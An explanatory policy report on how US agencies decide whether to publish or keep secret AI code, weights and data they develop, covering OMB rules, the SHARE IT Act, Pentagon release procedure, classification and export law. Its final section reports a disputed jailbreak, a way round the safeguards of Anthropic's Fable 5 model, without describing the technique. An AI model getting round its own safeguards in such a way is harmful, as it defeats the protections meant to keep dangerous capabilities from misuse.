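# How States Decide Whether to Publish or Keep Secret the Advanced AI Code They Develop

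## What can a state publish or withhold when it builds AI?

Governments write AI software as well as buying and regulating it. Armies use it to sort photographs, intelligence agencies use it to search and translate text, and civilian agencies use it to forecast weather or spot fraud. State-developed AI is AI software that a government body writes itself, or that contractors or funded laboratories write for it. Someone has to decide how much of each program outsiders may see. This is rarely a yes-or-no decision, because an AI system has several parts and an agency can publish one while keeping another secret.

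A program that recognises vehicles in aircraft or satellite images draws a box around each vehicle and attaches a label and a confidence score. City planners can use it to count traffic, relief workers to see which roads are passable after a flood, and armies to look for targets. Software like this, with both civilian and military uses, is usually called dual-use. Researchers have published the general method many times, and it is much the same for civilian and military users. The military purpose shows in the images the program learned from, the types of vehicle it can label and the settings an operator chooses.

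State-developed AI is a small and unusual part of the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies alone produced 87, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. The other two are classed as "other", and government has no category of its own. Epoch AI selects models for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so software that an air force uses to recognise vehicles would seldom qualify. The list also can't include models whose existence is secret. It is therefore good evidence that private firms build most of the strongest known models, but weak evidence of how much AI software governments write.

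*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren 2024), a paper for the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that large models require huge datasets, expensive chips and scarce talent, and that the Pentagon's AI plans depend on continued commercial innovation. The code a state develops itself therefore tends to be narrower, either a tool for one task or a commercial or published model that its staff have adapted with government data. In the second case, the secret part may be only a small addition to a model anyone can download.

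### The parts of an AI system

An agency that builds an AI model can publish or withhold its code, weights, data, test tools and documents separately. Source code, the human-readable instructions, contains nearly everything in ordinary software, but much of an AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) distinguish the training code, which produces the weights, from the inference code, which runs the finished model.

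| Part | What a recipient can do with it | What it would give away about the vehicle program |
|---|---|---|
| Paper describing the method | Understand the design and write a new version, given data, computing power and skill | Little, since the general method is public |
| Training code | Repeat the training, on the same pictures or on others | Little, unless the code contains the list of vehicle types |
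| Inference code | Run the model, given the weights | The image format, which may point to a particular camera |
| Model weights | Run the model at once, adapt it with further training, probe it for weaknesses | The vehicle types it can tell apart and, after some experiment, its blind spots |
| Training data | Train a rival model, look for gaps and errors | Which vehicles and places interest the state, and how sharp its cameras are |
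| Test tools and results | Check claims about accuracy | Which vehicles the program misses, and in what conditions |
| Operational settings | Copy the way the operator uses the program | What sets off an alert, in which areas, and at what level of confidence |

Withholding some of these parts protects little. The clearest case is an agency that publishes weights but withholds the inference code, which, as Seger and colleagues point out, outside developers can easily write themselves. Withholding weights while publishing the training code is a more serious barrier, at least for the largest models, because few organisations can pay for the computing needed to train them again. A vehicle recogniser is far smaller, and a university group can train one on a handful of graphics processors if it has the labelled pictures, which are scarce. For narrow tools of this kind, an agency probably has most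 reason to guard the data.

Weights and data are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. A model may memorise some of its training data, as the OECD's *AI openness* warns, so publishing the weights can expose pictures that the agency meant to keep secret.

How much a recipient loses without the training data depends on what they want to do with the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues in the explanatory notes to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data is not the AI equivalent of source code, because developers can modify a trained model without it. But Cable and Black, writing as staff of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argue in *Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software* that users who have the weights and training code but no data have only a limited ability to understand the model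 or to find and fix its vulnerabilities. An engineer could teach the published vehicle recogniser to spot tractors without seeing the original pictures, but would struggle to establish why it mistakes some buses for troop carriers.

### From full publication to full secrecy

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access to a model, from fully closed through staged release, hosted use and downloads to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar ladder with seven rungs. Most of the examples on that ladder are companies' models. A state has a few more choices, because it can share software across its own agencies and with allied governments. For the vehicle program the options run roughly as follows:

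- Full publication. The agency puts out the paper, code, weights, data and test results, and lets anyone use them.
- Partial release. It publishes the paper and the training code, say, and keeps the pictures, weights and settings.
- Delayed release. It publishes after a fixed period, or once a newer program has replaced this one.
- Limited access. Chosen outsiders use or inspect the program, and the public does not get a copy.
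- Sharing with allies. Partner governments receive the program under an agreement about who may see it.
- Sharing within government. The transport ministry can reuse the air force's code, and nobody outside the state can.
- Full secrecy. Only the people who need the program for their work know how it performs, or even that it exists.

An agency can combine several of these, with a paper in public, weights for two allies and settings for one squadron.

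A state can publish a withheld model at any time, but it cannot reliably withdraw one it has published. Once people have downloaded a set of weights, a hosting site can deter casual users by deleting its own copy, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that determined users can still find the model elsewhere or keep a local copy. The developer can also publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. This is the main argument for delay, and for staged release, in which progressively larger groups receive a model so that faults come to light before everyone has it. If an agency is unsure whether its vehicle recogniser would help an enemy, waiting a year leaves it free to publish or withhold the model. The drawback is that outsiders who might have found a fault in the first month would find it a year later.

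An agency can limit access in two ways. It can give chosen researchers a copy of the program, or it can keep the program on its own machines and let them send pictures to it. A copy can leak. The American technology company Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA language model only to researchers it approved case by case, but Seger and colleagues report that the weights were on the open internet a week later. Such files are small enough to pass around without leaving a record. If the program stays on the agency's machines, its staff can log requests and cut off anyone who abuses it, but researchers can learn only what the agency's interface allows.

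### Open-source and open-weight release

Open-source release means publishing source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights for download, with or without the training code and data. The distinction matters for states, but many people blur it by calling any downloadable model "open source". Meta's Llama models are open-weight but not open-source, because their licence restricts some uses and Meta has not published the training code. By the OECD's count, open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) in 2025. Training code is rarely published, and Stanford HAI found it under an open-source licence for only four of that year's 95 notable models.

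Two conditions of open-source release can conflict with military needs. First, an open-source licence may not discriminate between users or fields of use, so an air force that released its vehicle recogniser under one could not forbid a rival air force to use it, though a ban would do little to stop the rival anyway. Second, under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source AI system must come with its code, its weights and detailed information about its training data. A developer may withhold data that it cannot share, but must still describe where the data came from, what it covers, and how it was obtained, selected and labelled. For reconnaissance satellite images, that description would contain much of what an agency wants to keep secret. An agency that withheld it could still release the training code as open-source software, but could not call the whole system open source.

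A published model may be too expensive for many people to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total, before the cost of servers. A foreign defence ministry can afford that more easily than a local newspaper can. When a state publishes a model that large, those best able to use it may therefore be the ones the state worries about most. A small model that recognises vehicles can run on an ordinary computer, so publishing it spreads the benefits and risks more evenly.

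### Officials, contractors and grant-funded laboratories

Who wrote the code affects what the state may do with it, even when secrecy is not an issue. Code written by officials is the simplest case. US copyright law does not protect what federal employees write as part of their duties, so no copyright owner can block publication. In Britain, the Crown holds the copyright in officials' code and can license it.

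A contractor usually keeps the rights in its code and grants the government a licence, whose breadth depends on the contract and often on who paid for the work. The state may therefore be free to use a program but have no right to publish it. It may also lack parts of the system, such as the model weights. Dahlgren expects companies with closed models to refuse to hand over weights so that a competitor can maintain the system, and compares this to a long-standing problem with military hardware. In a helicopter-replacement programme worth nearly $70 billion, the US Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because it fell short on open-design requirements, and chose a supplier that offered full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. An agency that might later want to publish or inspect its vehicle recogniser has to negotiate for the code, the weights and the necessary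 rights when it signs the contract.

Laboratories that work under research grants start from the opposite habit. The university normally owns the code, and its researchers expect to publish, since their careers depend on it. The funder can attach conditions, including a duty to share results or a chance to see a manuscript first. (How agencies apply such conditions, and the release rules for their own code, is the subject of the next section.)

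A single system often combines parts that the state controls to different degrees. In a vehicle-recognition system, for example, a university team might design the recognition method under a grant and publish it with its code. A contractor then trains that design on government photographs and delivers the weights under a licence, so it keeps a say over them. Officers choose the vehicle types and the alert level, and the state alone controls those settings.

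### Three aims in conflict

The state wants security, meaning that rivals can't copy a capability or learn how to evade it. It also wants progress, and sharing code lets other agencies, firms and researchers build on work that taxpayers have already funded and find mistakes its developers missed. In a democracy, the public also has a claim to know what the state's software does, so that legislators, courts and citizens can hold somebody responsible when it goes wrong.

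The conflict is mild for some parts of the vehicle program. The useful measure is marginal risk, the harm a publication adds beyond what people could already do. Good vehicle recognisers are already public, so one more paper on the method adds next to nothing to an enemy's abilities and may help a relief agency. But judging each publication by its marginal risk can miss the total, and both the OECD and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warn that many small additions, each acceptable by itself, can build up into a large risk.

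The conflict between openness and secrecy is sharpest over test results. Suppose a program mistakes one school bus in fifty for a military lorry and misses lorries under a certain kind of netting. A legislator deciding whether the air force should rely on it needs both results, but an enemy could use the netting result to hide its lorries. The agency could withhold that one and publish the other, but then it alone would decide which failures the public hears about. It could instead show all the results to a few inspectors with security clearance, and everyone else would have to trust their judgement.

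## How do agencies decide whether to release AI code?

In the United States, the agency that holds an AI program decides whether to publish it, subject to federal rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's office, sets software policy for the whole executive branch, and Congress has made some of that policy law. The Pentagon also has its own additional procedure. Most of these rules favour openness (Britain has a similar open-by-default rule for government code). But the exceptions are broad, and agencies mostly decide for themselves whether one applies, so a lot depends on how much work their staff will do to release a program.

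### The AI memorandum of April 2025

The main rule for AI is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It requires agencies to share their custom-developed AI code, "including models and model weights", across the federal government if the application is in active use, whether their own staff or a contractor wrote the code. Agencies must also publish AI code as open-source software and maintain it in a public online repository, but only "where practicable".

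It is unclear whether the duty to publish covers weights. The sentence on sharing treats weights as a kind of code, which suggests that it does. But the next sentence lists "AI code, models, and data" as separate items, and the sentence on publication mentions only AI code. An agency could therefore defend sharing its vehicle recogniser's weights with other departments while publishing only the code.

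An agency may decline to share or publish in four circumstances:

- A law or regulation restricts sharing, such as patent law, export control or the rules on classified information.
- Sharing would create an identifiable risk to national security, to the confidentiality of government information, to privacy, or to the public's rights or safety.
- A contract prevents the agency from sharing.
- Sharing would create an identifiable risk to the agency's mission, programmes or operations, or to the security of its systems or staff.

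"Identifiable" is a low standard. An official can meet it by describing one way the recogniser's code might help somebody hide a lorry, even if textbooks already explain the same trick. The official doesn't have to consider how large the risk is, what publication adds to it, or what the public would gain, so the standard is easier to meet than a marginal-risk test. The same four exceptions also cover both duties, although showing code to the transport department is less dangerous than showing it to everyone. A careful agency would apply the exceptions separately to each duty and could reach different answers.

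The memorandum's limits on scope probably matter more for defence software than its exceptions do. It does not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, the legal category for intelligence, military command and weapons systems. It also does not cover AI that an agency uses for basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to produce a particular application for the agency. Its definition of "agency" includes the military departments but excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, "including laboratories engaged in national defense research and production activities". Contractors operate the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. The memorandum therefore covers a laboratory that the air force runs with its own staff but not one that a company or university runs for the government. The duties could still apply to a contractor-run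 laboratory's software once a covered agency acquires it for its own use.

OMB can withdraw M-25-21 as easily as it issued it, and the memorandum replaced one from the previous year. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so a newspaper that thinks publication was "practicable" has no claim under it.

### What the 2016 policy and the SHARE IT Act add

M-25-21 refers agencies to the Office of Management and Budget's *Federal Source Code Policy* (2016) for guidance on sharing code. That policy covers all custom-written software. Agencies must keep an inventory of it, make it available to other agencies, and obtain the rights to do so when they sign a contract. OMB evidently drew on the policy for the AI memorandum, since both refer to the "Export Asset Regulations", apparently a slip for the Export Administration Regulations. The 2016 policy also lets an agency's chief information officer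 (CIO) withhold code from other agencies whenever the CIO believes this is in the national interest, while M-25-21 has no such general exception. But the 2016 policy requires the CIO to approve and document every exception, and the agency to send OMB a short justification, which makes it harder for a project team to withhold its code without telling anyone.

Agencies complied unevenly with the policy. The Congressional Record's *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024) records a House debate in December 2024 in which Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, said the government's central catalogue had listed more than 6,000 code bases from 26 agencies by 2019. He added that many of the 24 largest agencies had still not posted their inventories and that the policy had no effective means of enforcement. The bill's Republican sponsor, Nick Langworthy, complained that agencies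 were paying contractors to recreate programs the government already owned.

Their remedy was the U.S. Congress' *SHARE IT Act*, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies required to share custom software under new law*. An agency must own its custom code, store it in at least one repository and give federal employees access to it, but the repository may be private. The agency has to publish only the metadata, a catalogue entry that records whether the code came from a contract, the contract number, whether the repository is public or private, and any link to it. A reader might learn that the vehicle recogniser exists and who was paid to write it, without seeing its code. This is still useful because journalists and members of Congress need to know a program exists before they can ask about it.

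The Act has no separate rule for AI. It defines source code as commands in a programming language, and weights are not commands. But the duty to store and share also covers "artifacts required to develop, build, test, and deploy the code". The recogniser cannot work without its weights, so they probably count as such artifacts.

Code is automatically exempt if it is classified, was developed primarily for a national security system, was developed by an intelligence agency, or could be withheld under the Freedom of Information Act. Otherwise, a CIO may exempt code only if another law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would create an identifiable risk to someone's privacy. Unlike under M-25-21, a general worry about the agency's mission is not enough, but an agency with that worry can still use a private repository.

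The Act and M-25-21 also exclude national security systems on different grounds. The memorandum's exclusion depends on how an agency is using the AI, while the Act's depends on what the agency mainly developed the code for. If the air force built its recogniser to find targets and later lent a copy to a flood-relief office, the memorandum would apply to the office's copy, but the Act would not apply to the program at all.

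The Act exempts the intelligence agencies. Section 6602 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 covers sharing AI for reuse among those agencies, but not publishing it.

Each agency's CIO must report every year on the code that the agency exempted, with a brief reason. Congress receives a compilation of both automatic and discretionary exemptions, with a classified annex if necessary, but the government has to publish a complete list of only the discretionary ones. The Act contains no penalty for an agency that ignores it, and it authorises no new money, though Raskin had warned that new money would be needed.

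### The state of the Act in 2026

Agencies had until 21 July 2025 to put their metadata online, according to GovCIO Media's *New SHARE IT Act Mandates Federal Code Sharing to Cut Software Costs*. The government's data portal, Data.gov, tracks which agencies have reported in a table titled *Federal Agency Source Code Repositories*. On 29 August 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the table listed 61 bodies, all marked "Not yet reported". They included the Department of Defense, OMB and the General Services Administration, which runs the portal.

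This is good evidence that reporting to the portal has failed, but poor evidence of how much code agencies have released. The Department of the Interior's *2025 Open-Source Software Policy* (2025) is signed and assigns responsibilities under the Act, yet Interior has the same entry as every other agency. So does the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which has built tools that generate the metadata automatically and offers them to other agencies through its *Enabling Reuse of Federal Source Code*. An agency might have hundreds of public repositories and still appear in the table as having reported nothing. Congress's auditors must assess the Act by 23 December 2026, and their report should provide better evidence.

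Some officials may also be working from a summary that is less precise than the law. HHS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, which the department marks as work in progress, describes one exemption as source code "identified by the agency's CIO", which suggests that the CIO is free to choose what to exempt. It also limits the Act to code created on or after 21 July 2025. The Act itself covers code that federal employees develop or revise from 21 June 2025, 180 days after enactment, so an old program comes under the law once its developers update it. Most AI programs need regular updates, so few would stay outside the Act for long. HHS still applies the 2016 policy to older code written after August 2016.

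### The Pentagon and the 20% target

For three years, the 2016 policy required each agency to release at least 20% of its new custom-developed code as open-source software. The exceptions for sensitive code did not reduce this target, and OMB expected agencies to meet it by releasing other code. In December 2017 Congress made this pilot programme a legal obligation for the Pentagon and asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit office, to check on progress.

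GAO's *DOD Needs to Fully Implement Program for Piloting Open Source Software* (2019) compared the Pentagon's plans and memoranda with six requirements chosen from the 2016 policy, and drew on interviews with officials in 11 parts of the department. The auditors did not examine code themselves. They took the share of code released, less than 10% in July 2019, from the government's catalogue. Seven of the 11 officials responsible for software had not heard of the legal mandate when the auditors raised the subject in December 2018, two months after the Pentagon's CIO had told the whole department about the pilot.

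The under-10% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the Pentagon had no inventory showing how much code it owned in total. Its CIO thought the department was too large to compile a complete one. Officials also couldn't agree on a unit for measuring code. Counting lines would undervalue small programs that took years of research, counting hours would undervalue a good idea that took an afternoon, and counting projects would ignore both size and effort. AI is even harder to measure, because a system may have only a few hundred lines of training code but billions of numerical weights.

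The Pentagon rejected GAO's recommendation that it meet the 20% target. It argued that most of its custom software was for weapons, that releasing such code was sensitive for national security, and that the policy allowed no national security exception to the pilot. GAO replied that the department could choose which code to release, so it could withhold the sensitive code and still had to meet the target. That would have been impossible if more than 80% of the code really was too sensitive to release. But the 2016 policy had exempted code for national security systems, which include weapons systems, from all its requirements, so much of the code the Pentagon was worried about arguably should not have been included when calculating the 20%.

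Neither side won the dispute. Under the policy, the pilot was due to expire in August 2019, a month before the audit came out, and GAO later closed its main recommendation as "no longer valid" for that reason. It closed the other three as implemented. One of those had called for a way to measure the percentage of code released, but GAO accepted a system for calculating the percentage of Pentagon IT systems that have released code. This percentage is easier to produce but less informative, since an IT system that has published one small tool could count the same as one that has published everything.

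### The Pentagon's release procedure

The guidance that satisfied GAO was the Department of Defense's *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022), a memorandum from the department's CIO dated 24 January 2022. It replaced the quota with a default. Software for anything other than a national security system should be "open-by-default", and the department should release it under an open-source licence unless one of three conditions applies:

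- A responsible official has determined in writing that it is critical technology.
- The government lacks the rights to release it.
- Another law, such as an export control, restricts release, and the software cannot qualify for unlimited distribution.

Critical technology here means information that advances the state of the art in an area of significant military use, or that relates to a specific military weakness of a potential adversary. The department wants managers to keep such work in separate modules from the start. Generally, only components that are "actually novel advances" should count as critical, not whole programs. Officials may share a critical module with partners under a non-disclosure agreement, or withhold it from all outsiders. They must classify it if revealing it could damage national security. For the vehicle recogniser, the department can therefore keep a new way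 of detecting vehicles through camouflage netting secret without also withholding the image-loading code.

Even in a national security system, the program manager may choose to release components that are not critical technology. The exclusion of these systems from OMB's rules and the SHARE IT Act therefore removes a duty but does not prohibit publishing.

Defence technical documents and software also carry a distribution statement, a label that tells anyone who holds a copy who else may have it.

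| Statement | Who may receive the material |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its US contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
| F | Only those whom the controlling office approves |

Only software that qualifies for Statement A can become open source. Software that meets the criteria for Statements B to F is "controlled technical information", which is unclassified but barred from release. The 2022 memorandum also warns against marking software as controlled when it does not meet the criteria. People are tempted to do this because they face no penalty for applying a restrictive label, but a wrong Statement A could end their career.

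Staff submit any text or program for prepublication review before it is released. Reviewers look for classified or controlled information and for conflicts with policy, and can clear the submission, clear it with changes or refuse it. The memorandum on open-source software went through this review, and carries a stamp from the Office of Prepublication and Security Review dated two days after the signature. A short policy paper is easy to check. A code repository is harder, because reviewers have to look through its comments, test files and past versions. Model weights are harder still, because nobody can tell by reading the numbers whether they contain a memorised photograph.

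After clearance, the team picks one of five standard licences (or seeks permission for another) and reports the release for the government's catalogue. If the team accepts corrections from the public, it must explain how it will test them. It keeps details of security flaws private until it has analysed and fixed the flaws. The CIO of a service or agency may also release "orphaned" software, because its program has ended and nobody else is left to request its release.

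### Rights in contractors' code

The Pentagon cannot release code it has never received. The 2022 memorandum therefore tells program managers to obtain the source code and everything needed to rebuild and test the software, and to secure the necessary rights in the contract.

Under the standard defence clause on custom software, those rights depend mainly on who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, the government receives unlimited rights and may publish the code. If the contractor shared the cost, the government normally receives "government purpose rights" for five years. During that period it can use the software and pass it to other contractors for government work, but it can't publish the code until the period ends and its rights become unlimited. If the contractor paid for everything, the government receives restricted rights, which allow little more than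 running the program. The parties can negotiate other terms.

The SHARE IT Act doesn't close this gap, because the rights it now requires agencies to acquire cover access, use and modification across the government but not publication. Even if an agency complies fully, the contractor may be able to block it from releasing the program outside the government.

AI raises two further problems. Federal procurement rules, from which the Office of Management and Budget took its 2016 definition of "software", exclude databases from the term, and it is not obvious whether a file of weights counts as software or as a database. A contract that mentions only software may therefore leave ownership of the weights, the most valuable part, open to dispute. Oversight also suffers if a contractor keeps sole control of a computer model that an agency uses for regulatory analysis, because the model is then not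 a government record and the public cannot request it under freedom-of-information law. The U.S. *Senate Report 118-213* on the SHARE IT bill gives this as a reason for the government to hold its own code.

Universities are usually freer to release their code. Under a federal grant, the government receives only a licence to use and publish the work for federal purposes. Defence contracts often forbid releasing even unclassified information without the contracting officer's approval, but this restriction does not apply if the officer has agreed in writing that the project is fundamental research. It is better to get that agreement before the work starts, because an official who is asked for permission once the paper is finished may see no benefit in granting it.

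### A worked case

Suppose an air force laboratory has built a program that recognises vehicles. Its staff wrote the training and inference code on top of a university's published design. A contractor, which paid part of the cost, added a module that finds vehicles under netting. The laboratory trained the model on classified reconnaissance images. A disaster-relief office uses one copy to see which roads are open, and a targeting squadron uses another. A company has asked for the program, and the laboratory's director must decide what to release.

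The air force is an agency under M-25-21, so the memorandum's duties apply to it. If a contractor had run the laboratory, the contractor would have had no duty of its own to publish. The squadron's copy is part of a national security system, which the memorandum does not cover. But the relief office's copy is in active use outside that system, so the memorandum covers the code the two copies share. The director cannot refuse to release that code simply because a squadron also uses it.

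She then has to check the rights to each part of the code. Officials wrote the training and inference code, so there is no US copyright to clear. The university's design came with an open-source licence, and the laboratory has to follow its terms. Some licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to disclose its source code. If the design came with such a licence, the laboratory should not have built the netting module into it, because the 2022 memorandum rules out open-source components that would force the disclosure of critical technology. The contractor shared the cost of the module, so the government cannot publish it for five years.

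The module would probably stay secret anyway. It is new, it has an obvious military use, and an official could justify a written finding that it is critical technology. The official would find it difficult to justify the same finding for the training code, which does what dozens of public programs do.

The pictures are classified, so they stay secret. The weights are the hardest part of the case, because M-25-21 tells agencies to assess whether a model may reveal sensitive details of its training data. If the laboratory can't rule this out, there is an identifiable risk to national security, and it may keep the weights secret. It could still release a second set of weights trained on aerial photographs that are already public. These would be less accurate on military vehicles but quite possibly good enough for counting lorries on a flooded road.

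The alert settings and the list of vehicles the program misses both reveal something about how the squadron works, and the exception for risks to an agency's mission covers them. The laboratory could test the second set of weights on public pictures and publish the results, which would give a relief agency the information it needs.

The laboratory sends the remaining package to prepublication review: a paper, the training and inference code, and a set of weights with test results from public data. A reviewer might find that a configuration file still lists the vehicle types the squadron cares about, or that a comment names the camera, and clear the package once someone removes those details. The package then receives Statement A and a standard licence, and goes into a public repository. Other federal agencies with the right clearances may also receive the original weights.

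Partial release is the likely result because nearly every check applies to only part of the program. A contractor's rights in one module do not extend to the code around it, and a classified picture does not make a training script secret. But partial release requires the director's staff to separate the modules, train a second model, clean the repository and answer the reviewers' questions, and none of that work helps the squadron. If she decides that partial release isn't practicable, the company has no way to challenge her under M-25-21. She can put the whole program in a private repository, give other agencies access to the parts they may see, and still comply with the SHARE IT Act.

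## When can the law make AI research secret?

An agency can keep its vehicle recogniser in a private repository, but that does not stop anyone else from writing and publishing a similar program. To prevent that, or to punish an employee who leaks the code, the government needs a law that makes the information itself secret. The United States has several such laws, which differ mainly in whom they bind. Classification covers information that the government owns or controls, while the secrecy rule for nuclear weapons binds everyone. Patent and export rules also bind private inventors and companies, but only when they apply for a patent or pass their work to foreigners.

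### Classifying what the government owns

Classification is an official's formal decision that information is secret because its disclosure could damage national security. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed, sets four conditions for it, all of which must hold:

- The person deciding has "original classification authority".
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
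- The information belongs to one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
- The official reasonably expects disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

The power to classify belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials whom the President designates, and those to whom they delegate it in writing. A laboratory director may well lack it. If an employee, contractor or grantee without this power produces something that seems to need secrecy, they must protect it and send it to an agency that can classify it. The agency then has 30 days to decide.

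The classification level depends on the expected damage: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who has significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. But the order gives nobody a right to enforce this rule in court. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper calls overclassification "rampant".

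Almost any military AI program would fit one of the eight categories, so in practice the decision depends largely on the damage test. An official could far more easily describe the damage from disclosing the recogniser's blind spots than from disclosing its image-loading code. The order also requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are secret and, where feasible, to put a small secret part in a separate addendum.

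The rules are harder to apply to model weights. Under the 2009 order, people who "reproduce, extract, or summarize" classified information must carry its markings over to whatever they produce, and no senior official needs to make a new decision. The order does not mention trained models. A cautious security officer would probably treat training on classified pictures as a kind of extraction, at least where the model might have memorised some of them.

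Officials are not allowed to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. If the air force's image recogniser makes mistakes about school buses, for example, the air force can't classify those mistakes just because they look bad, but it can if an enemy might exploit them. Outsiders have no good way to tell which reason the official acted on.

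If the official can't name an earlier date for ending classification, it normally lasts ten years, and it can last up to 25. A leak does not declassify information, so model weights that anyone can download may still be formally secret. Once an agency has declassified and released information, it can reclassify it only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention.

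The order's most important limit for research is that officials may not classify basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". The limit does not mention applied research, and it allows officials to classify basic research whose connection to security is clear. Officials normally could not classify a study of how image models learn, but they could classify a study of how to find tanks under netting. A general training method that improves every image model, including military ones, is a harder case because the order does not specify how direct the connection must be.

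### Research that the government pays for

The White House's 1982 classification order already contained the rule on basic research, but it did not settle what officials could do about unclassified university work that they considered useful to the Soviet Union. President Reagan answered that question in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

The directive covers fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes industrial development and proprietary research. Its policy is that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government is to use classification. Agencies may not otherwise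 restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, unless a statute provides for it.

Suppose a university group with an air force grant finds a better way to recognise vehicles. Under this rule, the air force can classify the result, if it meets the conditions in the executive order, or let the group publish it. It can't leave the work unclassified and ask the group not to publish because it is "sensitive". An agency has good reason to decide before it awards the grant, because if it classifies the work halfway through, students without security clearances might have to leave the project.

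NSDD-189 has limits. It is presidential policy, so a later president can withdraw it, although the George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in 2001. University research done under a contract that restricts publication usually falls outside the definition of fundamental research. The directive also does not cover research that a company pays for itself.

### Nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, creates a category called Restricted Data. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data on these subjects is in the category unless the government has removed it.

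No official has to decide that such information is secret, and the government does not have to own it. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home holds Restricted Data from that moment. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Ordinary government information is open to release until somebody classifies it, but nuclear weapons information is secret until somebody declassifies it. (Physicists had begun keeping fission results to themselves before the government required it.)

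The Act already covers some AI software because of its subject. It would cover, for example, a model that a weapons laboratory trains on warhead designs. A private chatbot that worked out an unpublished design detail might also produce Restricted Data, though no court has considered the question. Prosecutors seldom rely on the Act even where it plainly applies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, an American whom the government arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel. Some of the documents contained restricted nuclear data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead.

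### Patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop private inventors who apply for patents from disclosing their inventions. The Patent Office shows applications that might matter to security to the Defense Department and other agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order, which lasts up to a year and which the government can renew repeatedly. An inventor who violates the order can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years. The Act allows inventors to claim compensation.

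The number of secrecy orders in force passed 6,000 in 2022, up from about 5,100 in 2010, according to Patent Office figures that the Federation of American Scientists collects. These totals include inventions that the government owns or paid for, and do not show how many concern AI.

The Act is probably a weak tool against AI research, because it depends on someone applying for a patent. Many AI developers keep their methods as trade secrets or publish them without seeking a patent. If a researcher posts new training code online, for example, the Patent Office has no application to review.

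### Exports of published and unpublished software

Export controls require permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The Commerce Department regulates exports of dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations. Giving a foreign national controlled technology or source code inside the United States also counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

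Published software is generally outside these regulations. A company that emails unpublished, controlled source code to an engineer in another country may need a licence, but it generally doesn't need one to post the same code on a public website for anyone to copy. Some encryption software is subject to extra conditions. Results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish are also exempt. The distinction lets scientists publish papers without a licence, though it can look perverse, since publication reaches more foreigners than an email does.

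Publishing ordinary dual-use code would generally end export control over it, so export control is an odd reason for an agency to withhold that code. It is a better reason for withholding military items, which the State Department controls under separate rules. Those rules recognise public release once the responsible agency has approved it.

This system has no settled rules for model weights. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

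### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Thirteen months later, the same administration used export law to control two AI models that Anthropic, a private American company, had developed. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is a version with extra safeguards for public use.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because, as Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) points out, it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

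The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

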